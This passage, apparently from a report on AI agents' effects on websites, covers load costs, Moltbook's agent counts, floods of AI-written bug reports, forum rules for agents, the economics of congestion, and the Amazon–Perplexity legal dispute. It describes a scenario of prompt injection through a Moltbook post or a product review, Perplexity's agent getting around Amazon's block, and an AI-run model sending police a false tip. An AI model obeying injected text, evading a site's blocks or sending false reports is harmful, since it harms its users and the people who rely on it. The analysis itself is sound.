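But this requires every agent to use the interface. If only half of the tripled tasks go through it, the load is 1.5 + 1.5 × 1/5, or 1.8 times the old level. Five sixths of the tasks would have to go through the interface to keep the load at its old level. The requests also may not all take the same amount of work. A server can send a stored copy of a product page with little computation, while a call that starts a return requires it to check the order and update a database.

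The calculation also leaves out warehouse work. Tripling the number of returns triples the number of parcels that staff have to open, however few requests each agent makes.

### Extra readers cost bandwidth

An agent that only reads mostly uses a site's bandwidth and computing, and the site can buy more of these or get someone else to pay for them. The open-source project curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, serves about 75 terabytes a month, much of it to bots. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said this doesn't harm the project because a sponsor delivers the files (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

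Other sites have no such sponsor. The Stacks project, an online mathematics reference work, received 65,000 requests in one morning for entries in its bibliography, which has only 700. Its maintainers apologized to human readers for the slow pages and pointed out that a crawler could download the whole project from GitHub at once.

In 2023, bots were taking down the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, for a few minutes almost every day. EA Forum's *Forum update* (2023) announced a copy of the site for bots at a separate address, with the same data on different servers. The forum began redirecting any visitor whose user-agent string matched a known bot to the copy.

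This arrangement moves the bots' load to separate servers, where an overload won't interrupt people, so even a large increase in reading by bots may do little harm. But a bot that is disguised as Chrome stays on the main site, and the forum still has to pay for the second set of servers.

Whether extra readers justify the expense depends on the site. The forum software company Discourse (2026) advertised in May that its forums were "agent ready", with a structured data version of every page and an MCP server that applies permissions and rate limits. One forum owner asked in reply why he should let AI crawlers flood his server. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a product support forum might gain if AI systems passed on its answers, while the purpose of a social forum is for members to talk to each other.

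### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Agents that write can be a bigger problem than agents that only read, because people or other agents may act on what they write. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous in early 2026 when its agents appeared to be posting, voting and building reputations by themselves. It claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

The security company Wiz found that the agents registered on Moltbook had only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because Moltbook didn't limit registrations. People could also post directly while claiming to be agents, since the site had no way to check. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

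A few owners could have registered most of the agents, so a typical owner may have had fewer than the average of 88. Many accounts may also never have posted. The ratio is therefore good evidence that free registration makes agent counts unreliable, but weak evidence of how much agents do when a site lets them in. Moltbook also existed only for agents, so it can't be used to predict what would happen on a site built for people.

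Wiz discovered the ratio through a security failure at Moltbook. The site's web pages contained a key to its database, which is normally safe if the database restricts what the key can do, but Moltbook hadn't set up those restrictions. Anyone who found the key could read 35,000 email addresses, private messages and the access tokens of all 1.5 million agents, and could use an agent's token to act as that agent.

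Outsiders could also change posts, even for a while after Moltbook's first fix. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post that thousands of agents would read. If those agents had access to their owners' email or files, the harm could have spread well beyond Moltbook. Moltbook fixed the problems within hours of Wiz's reports.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that agents can cheaply inflate the number of participants in a market, so that it looks busy while its outcomes are unsafe. A site that reports a million agent accounts as a success may have attracted only a few thousand people and their programs.

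### Bug reports that arrive faster than people can check them

AI has made reports of security flaws in open-source projects easier to write, but reading them still takes a lot of time. Most of these projects depend on a few volunteers, and anyone can send them a report. Writing a convincing one used to take skill and time. Now a person can ask an AI model to find a flaw and describe it alarmingly, then send the result without checking it.

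A report sent to curl in May 2025 described an attack in detail, but it blamed a function that didn't exist in curl and included fake output from a debugging tool. Stenberg said that he wasted far too much time on it (Brockmeier). At the time, curl paid between $500 and $10,000 for each confirmed vulnerability, and he thought this encouraged people to send in reports on the chance of being paid. The project stopped the payments at the start of 2026.

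The reports got better, but they kept coming. In April Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. His estimates give roughly the following picture, with the number of reports in earlier years set at 100:

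| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years | 100 | 17 | 83 |
| 2025 | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| Spring 2026 | 400 | 62 | 338 |

Better reports therefore didn't reduce the maintainers' work. They had more reports of every kind to read, and about eight times as many real vulnerabilities to fix as in 2025. Some of the other reports described real bugs that weren't security risks. By late May curl was getting more than one security report a day, and Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about his working hours, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

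Other projects and programs had similar trouble:

- Google paused its bug bounty for open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (ITPro).
- Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments and accepts only reports that a person has checked by hand and can support with screenshots (heise online's *Due to AI*).
- The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards research on many projects, paused payouts. HackerOne, the company that runs it, said discovery had shifted out of balance with the capacity to fix flaws (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*).

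A broader study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that curl is an extreme case. It analyzed 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the study could count only AI use that reporters revealed or maintainers suspected. Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had judged, the share found valid rose by about 5 percentage points per quarter.

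AI can also reduce the work of checking. Liu and colleagues found that the share of maintainers' replies involving AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in 2026. That share is still small, and maintainers have to verify the AI's output. They rejected 24% of AI-generated instructions for reproducing a bug, compared with 5% of other instructions.

These projects received more reports without opening a dedicated interface, because reports became easier to write and the existing submission forms were enough. The projects are therefore strong evidence that agent work can overwhelm people when it takes little effort to produce, but not that a particular interface causes this. An interface that made submission even easier would probably add few reports, because filling in the form was never the hard part.

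The flood of bug reports may also be temporary. A HAProxy developer commented on Stenberg's post that AI tools were finding bugs more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports once the project had worked through the backlog. But Stenberg noted that the tools are still improving and that developers keep adding new bugs. Fixing real flaws also makes a project's users safer.

### How three forums treat reading and writing

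Some forums now let agents read freely but restrict what they can write. LessWrong, a forum about rationality, offers its posts and comments to agents as Markdown. An agent can write only in a draft whose author has given it a link containing a secret key. It can then comment, suggest changes or insert text, but the documented functions don't include publishing the post.

Most of the extra work falls on the person who asked the agent for help. If an agent makes fifty bad suggestions, the draft's author has to read them, not the forum's members. LessWrong also tells agents to suggest changes instead of making them directly, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Reports of problems with the interface are an exception, because they create work for the developers. The reporting function forwards each agent's message to the developers' chat channel, which a large number of agents could fill quickly.

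LessWrong launched the writing functions together with stricter rules. Text that an AI model wrote or substantially edited has to appear in a labeled block that names the model. Software estimates whether the rest of a post is AI-written and automatically rejects posts that score too high, even from established users (LessWrong). An earlier guideline asked authors to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, but the forum couldn't see how long they spent.

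The EA Forum (2026) labels AI writing instead of rejecting it. It first asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed trivial uses and others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely changed. Since July 2026 a detector has given each post one of three labels, from "Partly AI-written" to entirely AI-written, or no label. Readers can use the labels to decide whether to read a post. The moderators found the detector remarkably accurate but gave no error rate, and they expect to miss some posts that contain a little AI writing.

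Discourse changed its rules for agents on its own support forum, Discourse Meta. An earlier version barred AI systems from creating accounts or posting, and ended with "Read. Don't post." An agent asked to post something was supposed to tell the user to do it themselves (Discourse). The newer version lets an agent post or edit when a person explicitly asks for that exact action. It still forbids bulk downloads and tells agents to use the MCP server if they can (Discourse).

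The newer rule is easier for an honest user to accept, but the forum can't see the conversation where the user gave the instruction. An operator could tell a hundred agents to post and describe each post as explicitly requested. All three forums also have to deal with people who paste AI text into the ordinary editor. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a moderator describes using an AI agent to flag suspicious topics from new members, because checking them by hand took a small team too long.

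These policies show how forums can welcome agents as readers while giving them less freedom to write. The announcements don't include counts of agent visits or AI-written posts before and after the changes, so they can't show whether the interfaces increased either.

### The economics of congestion

The bug reports are an example of what economists call congestion, where each participant's activity makes the market slower or less useful for others. Job applications work much the same way. Suppose 100 people apply for 100 jobs and each sends 5 applications, so the average employer reads 5. If the applicants' agents send 50 each, the average employer has to read 50, but there are still only 100 jobs.

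An applicant who goes back to sending 5 applications will probably lose out to those who still send 50. So everyone has a reason to keep sending 50, even if they would all prefer to send fewer. Shahidi and colleagues warn that this could make it harder for employers to pick the right candidate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether such congestion could erase the gains from easier search.

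When writing takes little effort, applications can also become less informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before AI models could write proposals, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored theirs to the job, but afterwards they weren't. A tailored proposal had shown that the worker cared enough to spend time on it, and an AI model can produce one without that effort. Long, detailed bug reports have probably lost some of their value for the same reason.

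In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) used a mathematical model in which employers can observe an applicant's record but have to infer other qualities from material the applicant can manipulate. The more people with the same record differ in their ability to manipulate this material, the closer the best policy comes to judging them on the record alone. A curl maintainer who followed this policy would favor people whose earlier reports were correct, and newcomers would have little chance.

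To reduce this problem, Qian and Yu propose admitting people with strong records directly and letting some others compete through their applications. A project could likewise read every report from trusted contributors and reserve a few places each week for reports from strangers. The model does not give the number of places to reserve, and somebody still has to choose among the strangers' reports.

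Agents could also make better markets possible. Shahidi and colleagues discuss deferred acceptance, a method in which each applicant ranks the jobs and each employer ranks the applicants. The system first proposes each applicant to their top choice. Employers provisionally keep the candidates they rank highest, and the system proposes the rejected applicants to their next choices until no rejected applicant has any choices left. Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences, and sending extra applications is pointless. Few markets use this method because ranking thousands of options is tedious for people, but agents could prepare the rankings.

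### How limits fail when one person runs many agents

A rate limit caps how many requests or posts an account can make in a given time. It works well against one program that sends too much, but an operator can get around it by dividing the work among many accounts. If Moltbook had limited each agent to one post an hour, an owner with 88 agents could still have published 88 posts an hour. If the limit applies to a network address instead, and thousands of customers share a hosted agent, a few busy users can use up everyone's allowance.

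Rate limits are also too loose for tasks that need a person's attention. More than one security report a day put severe pressure on the curl project. The reports came from many people, so a limit of one report per account per day would have stopped almost none of them. Banning accounts didn't help much either, because people could open new ones the next day (Brockmeier).

A site could instead cap its total intake, for example at seven reports a week. This limits the maintainers' workload, but one person's agents could take all seven places and delay an important report.

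A quota that covers a verified person and all of their agents would be harder to evade. If Moltbook had limited each of its 17,000 owners to one post a day, they could have published at most 17,000 posts a day, however many agents they had. The site would need something like a personhood credential to enforce this, and an operator could still borrow or buy other people's credentials. The quota also wouldn't reduce the total if more people took part, which is closer to what happened at curl, where many people found reporting easier at the same time.

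A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 to submit a bug report and paying back $20 if the maintainers accept it. The reporter would make a profit on average only if more than half of their reports were accepted. At a success rate of 1 in 20, the reporter would lose an average of $9 per report. Dividing the reports among 88 accounts wouldn't reduce the loss, because every report needs its own deposit.

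A deposit would discourage careless reports, but it wouldn't discourage operators from sending many good ones. An operator whose reports are right 90% of the time would earn $8 per report and have a reason to send as many as possible. Honest amateurs might stay away, especially where $10 is a lot of money. About 16% of recent reports to curl were confirmed vulnerabilities, and if only those counted, the average report would lose its sender $6.80. Maintainers who kept the deposits would have an incentive to reject reports. They would still have to read each one to decide.

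**Human approval.** Requiring a person to approve each action may do little to limit how much an operator's agents do, because approving an action can take far less time than the work it creates for others. An owner who spends 5 seconds approving each of 88 reports finishes in about 7 minutes. If a maintainer needs an hour to examine each report, that creates 88 hours of work.

A project can ask for evidence that the person did more than press a button, as Nextcloud does with screenshots. But AI can fake this evidence. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) quotes a maintainer who received AI-generated screenshots of a user interface that didn't exist. curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports (Brockmeier).

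These limits may work better together. A site could apply rate limits to reading, where a short delay does little harm, and use both quotas and deposits for writing. It could waive the deposit for people with good records so that they don't pay for other people's carelessness. An operator that disguises its agents as separate people can still get around some of these limits, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that platforms will struggle to enforce limits against agents that scroll, click and pause like users. Deposits resist disguise better because humans and agents pay the same amount.

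### When more agent activity is a benefit

Limiting agents also prevents them from doing useful work. Many customers stay on phone contracts that don't suit them because comparing the alternatives is tedious. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such mistakes less common, which would reduce the profits companies earn from them. MIT's research group on the digital economy (MIT IDE) also suggests that agents could switch a user's phone carrier, negotiate an internet discount or check that their insurance is adequate.

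A rise in agent activity may be what users want. An agent that checks a thousand people's contracts every month creates new traffic, but it could save those people money. Companies may complain about the volume when their real concern is that customers can now leave easily. A rate limit can protect an overloaded support team or keep customers in unsuitable contracts, and people outside the company may not be able to tell which it is doing.

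When users compete for something scarce, they can't all benefit at once. If one agent checks a popular restaurant for cancellations every minute, its user may get a table sooner, but if every diner's agent does this, the restaurant gets more requests without having any more tables. By contrast, one customer cancelling a subscription doesn't make it harder for others to cancel theirs.

Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. (One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, but the views in the chapter are only the economists' own.) They suggest charging participants for the costs they impose on others, which would discourage pointless requests without banning useful ones. A website could charge a small fee for each request, or a fee for each post that a person has to review.

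This fee is harder to justify for the customer with the gloves. If the shop's terms allow the return, the customer was already entitled to the $12 but had found it too much trouble to claim. A shop that can't afford the extra returns could start charging for return shipping, but customers without agents would have to pay it too.

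## Responsibility for agents and power over access

If an agent's return of the gloves goes wrong, the customer, the company that runs the agent, or someone else could be responsible. Who is responsible also affects whether the shop can legally keep the agent out. A US appeals court partly answered this question in August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop in the user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not let Perplexity's AI products access its store. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

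According to PPC Land's summary of Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. In an October 31 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally evading identification. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment methods but disclaimed responsibility for data security.

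Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its agentic shopping tool. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). It later argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. A company can sue under it if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

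On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accesses customers' accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* traces this reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users gave that company their passwords. The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* reported on March 17,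 2026.

### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, canceled the injunction. Its decision depended on which computers communicate with each other when a customer uses the Assistant. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the sequence that the court described, which works roughly like this:

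1. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the customer's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with the next step, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in Comet, which sends any new request to Amazon from the customer's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this sequence. The court read "access" as entering a computer system, and concluded that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person. It regarded the Assistant as a tool, however advanced, and so concluded that the customer had entered Amazon's system.

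The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in favor of the accused. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. *Power Ventures* didn't settle the matter because it mostly examined authorization and assumed access without much analysis.

Amazon also failed to show that it needed an injunction to prevent serious harm. It had argued that the Assistant made shopping worse, but the court thought customers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use (SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026)). The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

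### More autonomous agents and cloud browsers

The ruling is narrow. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the result could be different for an agent with more autonomy or a company whose own servers communicate with the website.

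The argument that the customer does the accessing weakens as the agent makes more of the decisions. A customer who tells the Assistant to open a particular order has clearly chosen to enter that part of Amazon's site. One who says "keep my household supplied" may not know which shops the agent visits, and Perplexity's servers would choose nearly every step. In a related objection, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over Comet and had left unclear when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)).

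The second fact matters for many current agents. Muse runs in a virtual machine on Meta's side, and the browser in ChatGPT Work runs in OpenAI's cloud, so a company's computer contacts the website directly. These operators can't simply rely on the Comet decision. They could still argue that the customer is in charge, like someone who rents a remote computer. In a comment below McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman compares the ruling to the *Cablevision* case about a remote video recorder. The court held that customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, although the company owned the machines.

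### Contract claims and the case since August

The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray describes how LinkedIn used its terms against hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

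Amazon's position is more complicated, because its footnote concerns terms for users. Amazon could close a customer's account for using Comet, or sue the customer, but neither would be popular. To recover damages from Perplexity for breach of contract, it would have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted the terms. Otherwise, it could try a different claim, such as interference with its contracts or servers.

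On August 18, Amazon asked a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case (Yona (2026)). It argued that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering their secure systems (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)), and the case returned to the district court.

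On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation is unproven, but the August ruling assumed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so evidence that they do would reopen the question of access.

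### How the ruling affects the choice of channel

The ruling makes unofficial access less risky for an operator whose agent works in the customer's own browser. In the earlier model of an operator's choice, the expected penalty for covert access was 1 and the operator would pay up to 4.5 for the official channel. If the penalty fell to zero, covert access would be worth 6 instead of 5, and the operator would pay at most 3.5. The real change is probably smaller, because contract claims and technical blocks remain.

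Under the ruling, an operator can also reduce its legal risk by sending every request from the customer's computer, where a site has the most trouble distinguishing the agent from the customer. Signing requests is easier for an agent in a cloud browser, but its operator has less protection from liability under the CFAA. Some operators may therefore move agents onto customers' computers and leave their requests unsigned.

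An official channel still gives an operator the site's permission, which the ruling doesn't. An operator with permission has a good defense against a contract claim and needn't rebuild its agent whenever the site changes its blocks. Its customers also don't risk losing their accounts. These are reasons to use a retailer's returns function even if the ordinary returns page is legally safe. They don't apply at a site like Amazon, which offered Comet no channel.

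Site owners may also respond by opening channels for agents. A retailer that can't rely on the CFAA to remove an agent has more reason to set conditions that the agent's operator will accept. It could also spend money on better detection, which the ruling doesn't prevent.

### Who answers for a mistaken exchange

The Comet decision determines who "accesses" a computer under two laws. It leaves open who pays when an agent causes a loss. Suppose a customer asks an agent to return the $80 jacket for a refund, but the shop instead sends a jacket that costs $120 and charges the customer the extra $40. Any of four parties could be at fault, and each explanation needs different evidence:

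| Who might answer | What would have gone wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | The customer approved the exchange, or gave a standing permission that covered it | The permission, and an approval of the exact terms |
| Operator | The agent showed the wrong terms, or reported an approval that the customer never gave | A signature linking the request to the operator, and the agent's log of its exchange with the customer |
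| Model developer | The model chose an exchange despite clear instructions, or obeyed text hidden in a product review | A log of what the model read and produced, with the model's version |
| Site | The shop's function made an exchange when the agent requested a refund, or its description was false | The shop's log of the request and result, and a saved copy of the description |

More than one party may be at fault. If a review on the shop's website contained a prompt injection, the shop displayed it, the model followed it, and the operator let the model act without a check.

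Existing law partly settles who is responsible for an agent's actions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. A customer therefore can't cancel a transaction merely because an agent made it. A business can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

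Claims against model developers are harder. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not cover an unwanted $40 charge. An operator that buys access to a model will usually have to rely on its contract with the developer.

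Few people would go to court over $40. The operator's promises to its customers, the shop's returns policy and the card company's dispute process will probably settle most cases of this size. The records still matter, because someone has to decide which account of the transaction to believe.

### What each record can prove

A Web Bot Auth signature shows whose key signed the request. To prove this later, the shop has to save the signed headers, the time and a copy of the public key along with the operator's name, because the operator can remove the key from its website. The signature proves that the agent chose an exchange only if it also covers the request's body.

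A permission scope such as `orders:write` covers both refunds and exchanges, so it shows only that the agent was allowed to do either. A signed approval of the exact terms would show what the customer agreed to, but until Poppy includes one, the shop has only the operator's word for it.

The operator controls the agent's log and could edit it. One remedy is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, and to send the latest fingerprint to the customer or the shop at the time of the transaction. If the operator later changed an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. Matching fingerprints can't show, however, that an entry was true when the agent wrote it.

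A log that shows why the model chose an exchange is also a privacy problem, because it may have to include the pages the model read, including the customer's address and past orders. An operator could keep full logs of routine reading for a short time and logs of actions that move money for longer. Customers should be able to get their own records, since otherwise the party they are complaining about has most of the evidence.

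The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how much can depend on the operator. No user had requested the tip, and Anthropic developed and ran the model, so responsibility was unusually easy to assign. Even so, the police relied on Anthropic to tell them that an AI had sent it.

### Laws that require bots to disclose themselves

Laws on bot disclosure mostly protect people who read or talk to a bot, not the servers it visits. California's law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity and deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability.

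These conditions leave out much of what agents do. The jacket agent fills in a form, which a person might never read. The AI comments in the Zurich experiment on Reddit were deceptive, but the researchers weren't selling anything or seeking votes. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI in dealings with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. That helps a customer talking to a shop's chatbot, but not a shop employee who receives messages from the customer's agent.

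Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, is broader. Providers, meaning the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must get this information no later than their first interaction. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

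In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to meet the Article 50 duty to add machine-readable marks to content from generative AI systems already on the market. The proposal didn't delay the separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

Under this rule, an agent that chats with a shop's employee about a return probably has to disclose that it is an AI. The case is less clear if its provider designed it to talk only to its user, who already knows that it is an AI, but the user has it write to somebody else. An agent that only requests pages or calls `start_return` interacts with a server, and Article 50 wouldn't require it to sign the request or use a particular user-agent string.

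Perplexity's refusal to identify the Assistant to Amazon is therefore mostly a matter for contracts and technical standards. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves to servers as well. If sites could still refuse every agent that complied, the law would also give them more control over which tools their customers can use.

### The case for letting sites refuse agents

The site pays for the servers, handles complaints and bears some of the losses from fraud. It also has to protect customers who never chose to use an agent. An operator may test its agent carefully, but the site can't inspect the agent's code or the operator's security. A bank that has to repay a stolen balance has a strong claim to decide how software may access its customers' accounts.

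Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin). The comparison is fairly good for a company that presents itself as a place to shop and sends customers' orders elsewhere. It is weaker for a browser feature that customers use in their existing accounts. A delivery app can put a restaurant's name on a menu the app made, while Comet opens Amazon's store as Amazon designed it.

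A site has the strongest case for restricting agents when it sets rules for their conduct. It could require an agent to limit its requests, identify its operator and get approval for purchases. An operator can meet these conditions, and others can judge whether they are reasonable. Refusing all outside agents protects the site from the same risks, but it also protects the site's advertising and its own agents from competition.

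### The case against gatekeepers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers that offer helpful tools. It also says legal risk worries developers who merely help people use websites in new ways. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that independent journalists and researchers need such tools to study how platforms shape public discussion. The power to forbid any automated tool would let a platform block those that collect evidence against it.

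Their best argument is that customers may choose what helps them use a site. A customer may look at their own orders, and may use a screen reader or a password manager to do it. If an agent does nothing that the customer couldn't do by hand, the site needs a specific reason to object to it. The cost of serving an agent that checks the orders a thousand times a day can be such a reason, but the agent's recommending a cheaper product is not.

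With signing, security providers such as Cloudflare, which keep lists of approved agents, could decide this dispute instead of the courts. If a few of these companies left an agent off their lists, it could lose access to a large part of the web without any individual site considering whether to block it.

A well-known operator can send staff to fix the problem, while a start-up may not get a reply. It is harder still for someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop, with no company and perhaps no domain. That person could publish a key, but would have no record of good conduct to submit to a list that requires one.

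An open signing standard can coexist with this kind of power, as it does in email. Any domain can sign its messages, but the large mail providers decide which ones reach the inbox. Recipients get less spam as a result, while people who run small mail servers often struggle to get their messages delivered.

Supporters of the lists can reply that, without them, many small sites whose owners have no time to judge hundreds of operators may block everything that looks automated, including the laptop agent. A shared list at least lets some agents through, and a site can override it. Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's article, sees a similar conflict in the law, where server owners need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they need.

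List-keepers could reduce the harm by publishing their criteria, telling rejected operators the reason and offering an appeal. They could also apply the same tests to their own and their partners' agents. An outside auditor could check this by comparing refusal rates for agents that behave alike. These measures wouldn't help the person with the laptop much unless the criteria also allowed agents with no history to make a small number of requests, such as a few per minute.

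### Who governs the standards

The companies that apply the standards have more say over which agents get access than the organizations that write them, but those organizations decide what sites can request and what agents can prove.

| Standard | Where people develop it | Leading companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | An IETF working group | Cloudflare and Google, whose engineers wrote the September draft | Working draft |
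| WebMCP | A W3C community group | Google and Microsoft, whose engineers edit it | Draft outside the W3C's standards track |
| Poppy | Sierra, with design partners and a working group | Sierra and Meta | Version 1.0 |
| MCP | The Agentic AI Foundation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Block, which founded it | Open standard in wide use |

Web Bot Auth has the most open process of the four. The IETF has no formal membership, anyone can join its discussions, and a working group's chairs look for rough consensus instead of counting votes. Large companies still have an advantage because they can pay engineers to attend meetings for years and can test a draft on real traffic. A volunteer who writes an agent that runs on a laptop is unlikely to be able to do either.

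Anyone can join the W3C group that develops WebMCP, but the specification doesn't need approval from W3C members. Google could ship WebMCP in Chrome even though Safari's developers object, and websites might then support it because so many people use Chrome. Apple can keep it out of Safari, so each company's influence depends partly on how many people use its browser.

Poppy began with companies that make agents or sell tools for customer service. Opening the specification lets other companies use it, but it doesn't give them an equal vote on changes. Meta also has unusual influence, because sites that want Muse's customers have a reason to support whatever version Muse uses.

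Anthropic created MCP and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Cloudflare support the foundation, according to Neowin's *OpenAI and Anthropic launch Agentic AI Foundation*. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba also donated agent tools to prevent agent software from splitting into incompatible systems. A foundation makes it harder for one company to change a standard in its own favor, though most of the Agentic AI Foundation's supporters sell agents or services that agents use.

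PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on November 22 that rival AI companies were cooperating on further agent protocols and considered it essential that agents can communicate with one another. This cooperation did not include an agreement to admit each other's agents. Even if every company adopted the same protocol, Amazon could still use it to refuse Perplexity's agents.
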